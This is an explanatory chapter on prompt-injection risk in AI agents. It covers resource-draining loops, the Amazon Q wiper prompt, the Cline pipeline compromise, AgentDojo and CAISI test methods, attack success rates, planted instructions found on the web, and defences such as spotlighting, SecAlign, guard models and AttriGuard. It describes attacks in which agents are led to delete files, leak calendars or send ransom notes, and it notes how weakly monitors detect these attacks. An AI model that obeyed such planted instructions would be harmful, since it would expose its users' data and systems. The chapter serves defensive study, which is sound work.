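Long loops are expensive because the program sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If the context window starts with s tokens and grows by c tokens per step, the model reads s tokens in the first step, s + c in the second and s + 2c in the third. Over n steps, the total is

total tokens read = ns + cn(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With s = 5,000 and c = 2,000, an agent reads 140,000 tokens over ten steps and 10.4 million over 100 steps, about 74 times as many.

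Caching reduces the bill. Each prompt normally begins with the previous one, so the provider can store its work on that part and charge less for using it again. Only the new tokens cost the full price. By the last step, the model has read s + c(n − 1) different tokens, and everything else it read was a repeat. If U stands for that number, N for the total read and r for the price of a repeated token as a share of the full price, then

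bill = U + r(N − U)

measured in tokens at full price. The table assumes that repeated tokens cost a tenth of the full price (r = 0.1).

| Steps | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 | 34,700 |
| 20 | 480,000 | 86,700 |
| 50 | 2,700,000 | 362,700 |
| 100 | 10,400,000 | 1,222,700 |

At 100 steps, caching makes the bill about 8.5 times smaller, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps. The actual saving depends on the provider's prices and on how long it keeps the cache. The cache may expire while a slow tool runs, and if text near the start of the prompt changes, the provider charges for everything after it as new input.

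Caching also doesn't reduce the cost of tokens the model writes, which usually cost more than those it reads, so it would barely reduce the cost of a planted puzzle or of writing out long lists of numbers. It helps much more with repeated status checks, where each call is short and most of the cost comes from rereading. If each step added only 200 tokens to the same starting context, 42 steps would read about 14 times as many tokens as five steps.

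The growth can't continue forever. After 100 steps in the first example, the context window would have to hold more than 200,000 tokens. Once a program condenses the conversation, each step costs less, but the agent may have lost details it needs.

### Deleted data and the Amazon Q case

A single command can delete data, so an attacker doesn't need to keep the agent in a long loop. An attacker can also encrypt the data so that its owner can't read it. The agent needs only write access, as when a planted job advertisement made a chatbot change another user's email address.

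The best-known attempt to make an agent wipe data involved Amazon Q, a coding assistant that Amazon Web Services offers as an extension for Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 a hacker added a prompt to the extension that told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater".

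The prompt was part of the product that AWS distributed, not something the agent retrieved, so this was not indirect prompt injection. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reported that the hacker said they had submitted a proposed change to the extension's public code on 13 July and received administrator credentials. The prompt went out with version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

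AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) is consistent with this. It reports that an access token in the project's build system had overly broad permissions, and that the attacker used it to add code to the repository. A release then included that code automatically. AWS (2025) also reported a related flaw in its build service. If the service ran a change proposed by an outsider, that change could read the repository's access token from memory. As in the bird-identification project, a job that outsiders could start had access to the project's credentials.

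AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had prevented it from running, so the code changed nothing on customers' systems. The company revoked the credentials, withdrew the affected version, 1.84.0, and released 1.85.0. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but this figure doesn't show how many received 1.84.0.

One critic disputed AWS's assurance in The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, arguing that AWS couldn't confidently say that nothing had happened on the customers' side. A syntax error is better evidence than an absence of complaints, because code that can't run can't delete anything on any computer. But it doesn't show what else the attacker might have done with the token. Another critic asked when the attacker had obtained the token and whether it also gave access to other AWS repositories.

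A later problem in the same product was closer to an attack through retrieved content. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025), AWS acknowledged prompt injection flaws that Embrace The Red had reported. The attack required a user with an open chat session to have the agent access a malicious file. The agent could run some commands without asking for confirmation, including `find`, which can search for files and delete the ones it finds. A developer might consider the command safe because searching alone changes nothing.

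### Limits on spending and ways to undo damage

Software often lacks limits on the resources it can use. Of the 295 security advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected, 12 were labelled as allocating resources without limits and 11 as uncontrolled resource consumption. The labels don't show whether a model was involved. A developer can limit an agent's steps, running time, tokens or spending, and each limit stops different attacks. A step limit would end the repeated status checks but not a planted puzzle, which can use thousands of tokens in one step. A token limit would stop both. None of these limits helps against a blocker document, because the refusal it causes is short and uses few resources.

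Zhou and colleagues tested limits on tokens and tool calls against their attack. The limits capped the cost, but the attack still often succeeded against most models, using as much of the allowance as it could. With a limit of 20 steps, the agent in the table would still read 480,000 tokens before stopping.

A limit also doesn't distinguish an attack from a difficult task. If a programmer asks an agent to update a large project and the work takes 60 steps, the same 20-step limit stops it a third of the way through. Raising the limit to 60 lets the programmer finish but gives an attacker 60 steps as well. An attacker may even want the task to stop early, because the user then pays for the work and gets no answer. Kumar and colleagues warn that users who reach a token limit may pay for an incomplete or empty reply. A spending limit shared by a whole company is riskier still, because one compromised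 task can use up the budget and leave everyone else without the agent.

Pausing an agent is often better than stopping it, because a legitimate task can still finish. The program can save the agent's progress, show the user what it has spent and ask whether to continue. This won't work for a job that runs unattended at night. Limits can also be set by task, since looking up a forecast should take one or two calls even if updating a project takes 60. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with its normal pattern. They found that checking content was not enough, since their planted text was no more unusual than ordinary tool descriptions, and monitors that looked for unsafe behaviour flagged under 3% of the attacks.

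The equivalent protection against deletion is being able to undo it. A program can move files to a recycle bin instead of erasing them, keep earlier versions of a document, or wait a day before carrying out a deletion. Backups protect against commands that bypass these measures, but only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete the backups too. The Amazon Q prompt targeted cloud resources as well as local files, so a backup in the same cloud account might not have survived if the prompt had worked.

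Making actions reversible interferes less with legitimate work than a step limit does, because the agent can finish its task and the user can correct mistakes afterwards. But restoring a backup loses any work done since it was made, and a user who needs to erase private data or free up a full disk doesn't want hidden copies. Restoring an agent's memory may also bring back a planted instruction. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so the program has to check them before they happen.

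## How often attacks succeed, in tests and in recorded incidents

Reported success rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because some models resist planted instructions better than others. The tests also differ in what counts as success, how many attempts the attacker gets and which safeguards are on, so a rate means little without those details. Nobody has a success rate for attacks outside the laboratory, because researchers have found plenty of planted text on the web but rarely know whether an agent followed it.

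### How a test works

Many researchers use AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from ETH Zurich. It simulates a bank, a travel booking service, the messaging app Slack, and an office with email, calendar and file storage. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Each case pairs a user task with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants the agent to do.

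A case built around Ana's assistant would run like this:

1. The test program fills a simulated mailbox, including an email from the dentist that moves an appointment to Thursday.
2. It inserts a planted instruction at a prepared spot in one of the emails, telling the agent to send Ana's calendar to a stranger.
3. It asks the agent to update the appointment.
4. The agent reads the mail and calls tools until it stops.
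5. Ordinary code inspects the simulated account. One check looks for the Thursday appointment, and the other looks for a sent message containing the calendar.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that these checks do not use a second language model as judge, which might get some cases wrong. The same final state of the mailbox always produces the same verdict.

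The two checks allow four outcomes. Suppose the program runs 100 cases with these results:

| | Agent did what the attacker wanted | Agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the user's task | 5 | 80 |
| Agent did not complete it | 3 | 12 |

The attack success rate, the share of cases in the first column, is 8%. Utility, the share in the first row, is 85%. In five of the eight successful attacks, the user also got what she asked for, so she would have no reason to look through her sent mail.

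Researchers who propose a defence usually report both attack success rate and utility, because neither score is much use alone. For example, an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, but its utility is also 0%.

AgentDojo also runs the injection tasks by themselves, as if the user had asked for them, to check whether the agent can do what the attacker wants. The experiment by Rall and colleagues on stealing company secrets had no such check.

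Code that inspects a mailbox can detect that a calendar was stolen, but it can't easily detect that the agent gave its user a misleading summary. *AgentDojo* also describes the attacks in its first version as relatively simple.

### Known attacks and attacks made for the target

A static attack test uses the same set of texts on every model. It is easy to repeat, and it shows whether a new version is more vulnerable than the last to attacks its developer already knew about. But developers can train their models on published attacks, and a better score may then be weak evidence that a model can resist new ones.

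In an adaptive test, the testers revise the attack based on how the system responds, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. But the result depends on the testers' skill and patience, so a low success rate may only mean that they ran out of ideas.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was then among the best performers on the AgentDojo benchmark. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

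The testers developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on office tasks they had set aside, so the result doesn't just reflect wording that suited a few particular tasks. The same attacks also worked in the bank, travel and Slack settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the victim's agent. The model is now two years old, so the 81% is not an estimate for current products. The gap of 70 percentage points is the more lasting result, because it shows how far a static test can underestimate the danger. Static tests also make published defences look stronger than they prove to be when researchers tailor attacks to them.

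CAISI also added injection tasks that AgentDojo lacked, including downloading and running a program, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing phishing links to everyone the user had a meeting with. Across five tasks of varying severity, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious script often succeeded, and this is one of the most harmful outcomes because the attacker can do almost anything afterwards. The task with the most steps was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send a ransom note. It succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because of the harm it would do.

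Static tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them, and now uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker. On indirect injection, the share of attacks the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so the share that succeeded fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

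That is a large improvement, but OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. A model can become very good at resisting the kinds of attack one attacker uses while remaining vulnerable to others, and a test based on the same attacker would not reveal those weaknesses. In its static jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, and a similar precaution here would make the 0.21% result more convincing.

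### One attempt and many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Making the model more resistant delays the attacker but doesn't stop them. Reducing the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of success from about 69 to about 693.

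The table compares the formula's predictions with published results. CAISI tried each of the attacks on its five tasks 25 times. Gray Swan, a security firm, has tested several of Anthropic's Claude models with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one of them, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for two later ones. VentureBeat took the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's system card, in which Anthropic describes its testing. The last column gives the formula's predictions, calculated from the one-attempt rate.

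| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
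| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate in every row, and by a wide margin when there are many attempts. This is probably because some scenarios in a test are more vulnerable than others. Suppose a test has ten scenarios. In nine of them the attack never works, and in the tenth it works 10% of the time, so the average is 1%. After 100 attempts at each, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the tenth scenario, which is 10% of the scenarios, whereas the formula predicts 63% from the 1% average.

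The same holds for any mix of scenarios. If scenario i has success rate p_i, the correct figure is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all the scenarios. This is never higher than the figure from putting the average rate into the formula, because the curve flattens as p rises.

A lower total is only partly reassuring. A patient attacker is almost certain to succeed against an agent in the tenth scenario, and the agent's user can't tell this from the published average.

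Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. The formula assumes that the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, which is roughly true of a program that repeats the same text. A person who learns from each failure improves, as the testers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. However, a company that notices the first failed attempt can block the sender and prevent the rest. A real attack's chance of success can therefore be higher or lower than the formula predicts. The formula mainly shows that developers shouldn't quote the success rate of a single attempt as if it were the overall risk.

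An attacker who plants text on a public web page gets a new attempt each time a different agent reads it. If a million agents read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, the expected number of successes is 2,000, whether or not the attempts are independent. The actual number would probably be very different, because the 0.2% comes from selected attacks in chosen scenarios, and an ordinary agent summarising a page may have no access to anything worth stealing.

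### Results for current models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a more cautious description, reporting that it performed "similarly or better" compared with Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation included. The card adds that Opus 5.5 is in some respect more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. When tested as an agent without the finished product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 also had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models compared. Those requests came from users rather than retrieved content, so a low refusal rate is compatible with better resistance to prompt injection.

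Attacks on Opus 5, released in July, succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. According to the passage that Schneier on Security quotes, the next best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. All the models faced the same benchmark, so it is reasonable to conclude that Opus 5 did better on it than the others. However, the company that published the comparison also made Opus 5.

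OpenAI also reports how GPT-6 Astra performed against attacks collected by Gray Swan. Gray Swan runs contests, called arenas, in which people try to hijack agents, and it keeps the best attacks for later use. The test used 1,810 of these attacks from the first months of 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The attackers' aims included stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments. With Astra's safeguards on, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% across 15 attempts per scenario.

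Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5 can't be compared with OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra, because the two companies' tests differ. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports 27.0% and Anthropic reports 20.0%, even though both figures come from the same number of attempts and attacks from the same firm. The companies may have used different sets of attacks, versions of the model or settings.

These benchmarks are also less adaptive than the contests that produced the attacks. Contestants could adjust their attacks to the models they were targeting, but Gray Swan replays the collected attacks against new models as a fixed set. The contests behind the Astra test ended months before Astra came out, so the 8.5% comes from attacks that were probably not tuned to Astra.

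GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse in another OpenAI test. The agent had to complete a browsing task on a computer without internet access, where it could find a simulated message board. Messages on the board encouraged it to disclose private information or approve access for someone who shouldn't have it. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed the instructions in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of what happens in normal use. Sol now has three published rates for following planted instructions, 20%, 27% and 52%, and none of them is a general rate.

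CAISI, which tests models but does not build them, has since reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek remained more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models.

#### The surface and the safeguards

Much of the variation in attack success rates comes from the surface, the kind of software through which the agent encounters the attacker's text. VentureBeat's coverage, including *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, reports Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which show this within a single company's models.

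| Model | Surface | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Web browser | Average per attempt | Off | 31.5% |
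| Opus 4.8 | Web browser | Average per attempt | On | 0.5% |

The first row shows no successful attacks on Opus 4.6, but other rows do. The graphical interface is harder to defend, though the figures don't show why. The agent's lengthy reasoning in that test may have contributed, since the reasoning setting affected the results for Opus 4.8. With safeguards on and reasoning off, no browser attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in any of the 129 environments.

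*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo settings, with two attack surfaces, and found that a ranking from one set of conditions does not necessarily hold in another.

The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 is the share of individual attempts that succeeded. Counting scenarios gives a higher number, because a scenario counts as broken if even one attempt in it succeeds. If ten scenarios each had ten attempts and one success, the rate would be 10% per attempt and 100% per scenario. A reader who compares a per-attempt figure from one document with a per-scenario figure from another could rank two products in the wrong order.

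The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser-based attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. This is a good result, but it can't establish that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of situations, and attacks were equally likely to succeed in each, a true success rate of about 2.3% would produce no successes one time in 20. But someone chose the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and attackers will look for situations the tests left out.

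Developers publish more about these attacks than they used to. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 had one section on them, which covered known attacks on a single surface. Five months later, the Astra card included new automated attacks and an outside benchmark. But each developer still chooses which surfaces to test and which results to publish.

### What is on the public web

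In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions on the public web. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that adds snapshots of two to three billion pages a month. The search had three steps:

1. A program picked out pages containing well-known phrases from prompt injection, such as ones addressed to any AI reading the page.
2. Google's Gemini model judged what each suspicious passage was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
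3. People reviewed the results.

The second and third steps were necessary because most pages containing such phrases were research papers, blog posts and teaching material about prompt injection.

The remaining cases were mostly unsophisticated. Some authors had hidden jokes in their pages, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include useful context, or tried to get assistants to recommend their business over competitors. At least some of these promotional instructions seemed to come from automated marketing software. Some sites had instructions for AI agents to stay away, and one tried to send them to a page that streams text without end, a crude form of the resource attacks in the previous section.

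Google found only a small number of instructions aimed at stealing data, and the example it shows was a site owner's experiment. Some other pages contained instructions for the agent to delete the files on the user's computer, which Google thought were unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found 32% more instructions in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the number of pages, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Three months is also a short time for judging a trend, although Google expects such attacks to become more common and more skilful as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection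 is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint published its own evidence of planted instructions in the same week.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the same month, gives absolute numbers. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases that suggest prompt injection. They checked the 27,860 matches, partly by hand, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. They found about 3,300 more through two search services for internet-connected devices and servers.

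The researchers also worked out who had put the instructions in the Common Crawl pages there.

| Who placed the text | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's own operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone whose content the site publishes, such as an employer with a job advertisement | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user, for example in a comment | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Instructions left by a stranger on someone else's page, the case that worries most people, made up at most a fifth of the total, and comments made up under 2%. Site operators can be attackers too, but many of these operators seemed to be defending their own pages. In the whole collection, roughly 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to find out whether a visitor was a bot, and about 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. The most common instruction was to output random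 numbers, which would spoil an automated copy of the page without stealing any data.

Very few people wrote original instructions, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as code comments, and many of the rest used colours or sizes that hide text from people.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the instructions worked. They had 13 models summarise pages containing them, with each page in four formats, for 5,200 trials in total. When the models received plain text, compliance reached 8% for some of the smaller ones. When the format preserved the page's structure, it fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Models are apparently more likely to treat a sentence as separate from their task when the format shows that it is inside a code comment. This looks more hopeful than the experiments by Ye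 and colleagues, in which models largely disregarded the markers around tool output, but the instructions here were cruder and the models had no tools to misuse.

Both studies can find only instructions that use familiar phrases. Skilled attackers have good reason to avoid those phrases, because the filters in AI products look for them too. The email in the EchoLeak attack never mentioned an AI, and neither search would have found it. The finding that attacks on the web are unsophisticated is therefore partly a result of the search method. The studies do show that a great many people have tried simple attacks, and that these seldom work.

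Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything that requires a login. Google says people have found prompt injections on social media and that it plans a separate study. Nobody outside the companies that host private mailboxes, calendars and shared documents can search them, and the most serious demonstrated attacks came through these sources.

### Incidents and losses

An instruction planted on a web page is evidence that someone attempted an attack, but an agent may never read it, or may read it and not obey. Demonstrations by security researchers show that attacks can work. EchoLeak, for example, proved that a real product could leak data, though nobody has reported a loss from it.

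Attacks that reached people who had not agreed to take part are much rarer. The hacker's prompt in Amazon Q reached customers, but it shipped as part of the product, and a syntax error kept it from running.

Cline's developers used an agent to sort fault reports, which anyone could file on the project's public page. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an instruction in a report's title could make this agent run commands, and that an attacker could get from there to the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Later that month, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line package, which also installed OpenClaw, another agent, on the computers of people who installed it. OpenClaw is not malware, so the known harm was unwanted software rather than stolen data, but an attacker could have used the same access to distribute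 malware that stole data.

Cline's pipeline had much the same weakness as the one in the invented bird-identification project. Attacks like this are also hard to count. The people who installed the package were victims of a stolen credential, and would have noticed only a strange program on their computer. Someone recording the incident might mention the credential but leave out the planted text that could have exposed it.

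| Evidence | Example | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text in public places | 12,075 instructions in half of one Common Crawl archive | Unknown, since nobody recorded which agents read them |
| Demonstration on a real product | EchoLeak | None reported |
| Attack that reached users | Cline's package | Unwanted software on users' computers |

### Why the record is incomplete

Victims of data theft may not report it because they may not notice it, as EchoLeak and ShadowLeak showed. The companies that run these products hold the logs that could reveal an attack. When such a company says that it found no affected customers, outsiders can't check how thoroughly it looked, or whether its logs would show if an agent had read an email for an attacker rather than for its user.

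Flaws can go unrecorded too. Companies often pay bounties to researchers who report security flaws privately, as Google does through its AI Vulnerability Reward Program. The company may not publish an advisory afterwards, because advisories exist mainly to tell customers to install an update, and customers have nothing to install when the product runs on the company's own servers. If the researcher doesn't write about the flaw either, no public catalogue lists it, and customers who used the product before the fix never learn that they should check for stolen data.

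Even when a flaw is published, its standard label may not show the model's role, so searching vulnerability catalogues for prompt injection finds only some of the cases. Published accounts are also skewed, because security firms write up striking demonstrations that attract customers, while businesses that have lost data usually have strong reasons not to disclose it.

The most basic unpublished figure is how often agents read untrusted content. Without it, even a complete list of successful attacks would not give a rate. For now, the record supports only the rough conclusion that simple attempts are common, skilled researchers keep finding ways into real products, and confirmed losses are few. Confirmed losses are probably few in part because attackers still find older methods easier, as Google suggests when it writes that criminals weigh costs against benefits. Some losses may also have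 gone unnoticed or undisclosed, but the public evidence doesn't show how much this lowers the count.

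## Defences that change the model or filter its input

A developer can try to stop an agent from obeying planted instructions by marking the text it retrieves, training the model to ignore instructions in that text, or adding a detector. These defences leave the agent's tools and permissions unchanged, and they all rely on a model to distinguish an attacker's text from the user's, or an unwanted action from a requested one. An attacker who fools that model can still reach everything the agent has access to.

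### Marking the retrieved text

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, changes how retrieved text looks to the model. The simplest version puts special markers before and after the text. Another puts an unusual character between the words, so that an email might read "Your^appointment^is^now^on^Thursday". A third encodes the whole text, which works only with models that can decode it reliably. In each version, the program tells the model how to recognise the marked text and not to follow instructions in it.

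Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text. When Ana asks for a summary of an email, the program puts her request below the email as well as above it, so the planted text no longer comes last. This assumes that planted text works by distracting the model from the user's request.

Both methods change only the prompt, so a developer can use them with any model. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) present new defences and also test these methods on AgentDojo. The table gives average attack success rates across several fixed attacks. The first two rows come from *AttriGuard* and the rest from *AgentSentry*, which used the version of Spotlighting that puts markers around the text.

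| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 18.3% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 14.1% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 27.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.9% | 39.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 28.1% | 29.8% |

Spotlighting made little difference on most of these models. This is consistent with the probe experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which models largely disregarded the markers around tool output. Sandwiching reduced the attack success rate on all five models, but about half or more of the attacks that worked without it still succeeded. It also helped four of the five agents complete more of their ordinary tasks, so a developer might use it even when not concerned about attacks.

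### Training the model to rank or ignore instructions

The instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, ranks instructions by role, from system messages at the top to text from tools at the bottom. The model trains on examples that contain conflicting instructions and learns to follow the higher-ranked one. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training made GPT-3.5 follow high-ranking instructions much more reliably, with little loss on other tests. But the model still violated the ranking in a significant number of cases after harmless formatting changes.

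The ranking also does not protect a model that mistakes a web page's text for the user's, as happened in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

StruQ and SecAlign, two methods from Sizhe Chen and colleagues, divide the input more simply, into one channel for instructions and one for data. The program puts the user's request in the first channel and the retrieved text in the second, with reserved tokens between them. It removes any copies of those tokens from the retrieved text so that an attacker can't imitate the boundary. StruQ trains the model on examples that have instructions planted in the data channel and a correct answer that responds only to the user's request.

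SecAlign also trains the model away from the wrong answer. Each training example has a prompt x, which contains a request and some data with a planted instruction, and two possible answers. The preferred answer, y₊, does what the user asked, and the rejected answer, y₋, obeys the planted instruction. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x))])

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was before training and the rejected answer less likely. Developers also use this method, called direct preference optimisation, to train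 models on people's choices between two answers.

Suppose Ana asks for a summary of an email that contains a planted request for her calendar. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the summary twice as likely and the answer that reveals her calendar an eighth as likely, the difference in brackets is log 2 − log(1/8) = log 16. With β = 1, σ is then 16/17 and the loss falls to about 0.06.

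The formula does not account for where an instruction came from, so the model could reduce the loss just by learning to recognise the kinds of planted instruction in its training examples. It would then still be vulnerable to new kinds.

On a small Llama 3 model, He and colleagues found that StruQ and SecAlign both reduced the success of two fixed attacks from 11% and 17% to zero. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 35% without a defence to 24% with SecAlign and 18% with StruQ. Training doesn't always reduce task completion. With Meta SecAlign, a later version for a larger Llama model, the share rose from 60% to 78%. He and colleagues attribute most of this gain to fewer syntax errors in the model's tool calls, which is unrelated to security.

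### Detectors and guard models

A developer who can't retrain the model can use another program to check its input or its actions. LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production and has released as open source, combines several checks. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that looks for explicit attack phrases in incoming text, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. AlignmentCheck uses a larger model to read the agent's reasoning as it works and judge whether the agent has strayed from the user's goal. CodeShield searches code written by the agent for known security flaws.

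Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate this with a trip-planning agent. The agent retrieves a page from a travel site that contains hidden instructions to send the user's chat history to a stranger. If PromptGuard detects the instructions, it removes the page before the agent reads it. If not, AlignmentCheck should detect that the agent has switched from planning a trip to summarising old conversations, and stop it before it sends anything.

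Setting a detector's threshold to catch more attacks also makes it flag more harmless prompts. PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of the English jailbreaks in Meta's private test set when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Its predecessor caught 21.2% at the same false-alarm rate, although the two versions scored almost the same (0.98 and 0.987) on a standard measure that averages over all thresholds. A smaller version of PromptGuard 2 caught 88.7% and took 19 milliseconds to check a passage of 512 tokens, compared with 92 for the full version.

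A 1% false alarm rate is high for an agent that reads a lot. If a company's agents read 10,000 documents a day and ten are malicious, a detector with those scores would flag nearly all ten but also about 100 harmless ones, so roughly nine out of ten alarms would be false. The 97.5% detection rate was also measured on jailbreaks typed by users, which tend to use well-known phrases that a planted instruction worded like a routine office request would not contain.

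He and colleagues measured what several detectors did to an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, again using fixed attacks.

| Detector | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 57.6% |
| PromptGuard | 9.6% | 40.2% |
| Protect AI's detector | 3.6% | 32.6% |
| PIGuard | 0.9% | 34.8% |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% | 54.4% |

The three trained classifiers at the top of the list blocked attacks partly by preventing the agent from working. PromptArmor, a method that shares its name with the security firm, did better than all three. It uses an ordinary language model to find and delete instructions in retrieved text. He et al. suspect that recent models have already seen these attacks in training, in which case the result may not carry over to new attacks.

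### Testing what caused a tool call

AttriGuard and AgentSentry, two defences from 2026, test whether the agent would still make the same tool call if the retrieved text gave it the same facts but no instructions. This is meant to avoid judging the text at all.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to add the dentist's appointment to her calendar. The email gives the date, but it also contains a planted line asking for a copy of the calendar. The agent proposes two tool calls, one to create the appointment and one to send the calendar to the attacker. AttriGuard then does the following:

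1. A second model rewrites the email so that it no longer reads as a command. "Send the calendar to this address" might become "The text mentions sending a calendar to an address".
2. The agent's model chooses its next step again, with the same request and the same record of past actions, but with the rewritten email.
3. AttriGuard compares the two sets of tool calls. It allows a call that appears in both. If only the details differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request.
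4. It blocks any other call and tells the agent to concentrate on the user's task.

The new appointment appears in both sets because Ana asked for it. The call that sends out the calendar should disappear, because only the email contained that instruction.

He and colleagues define the quantity they would like to measure as the "control effect" of the retrieved text on a tool call c:

control effect(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

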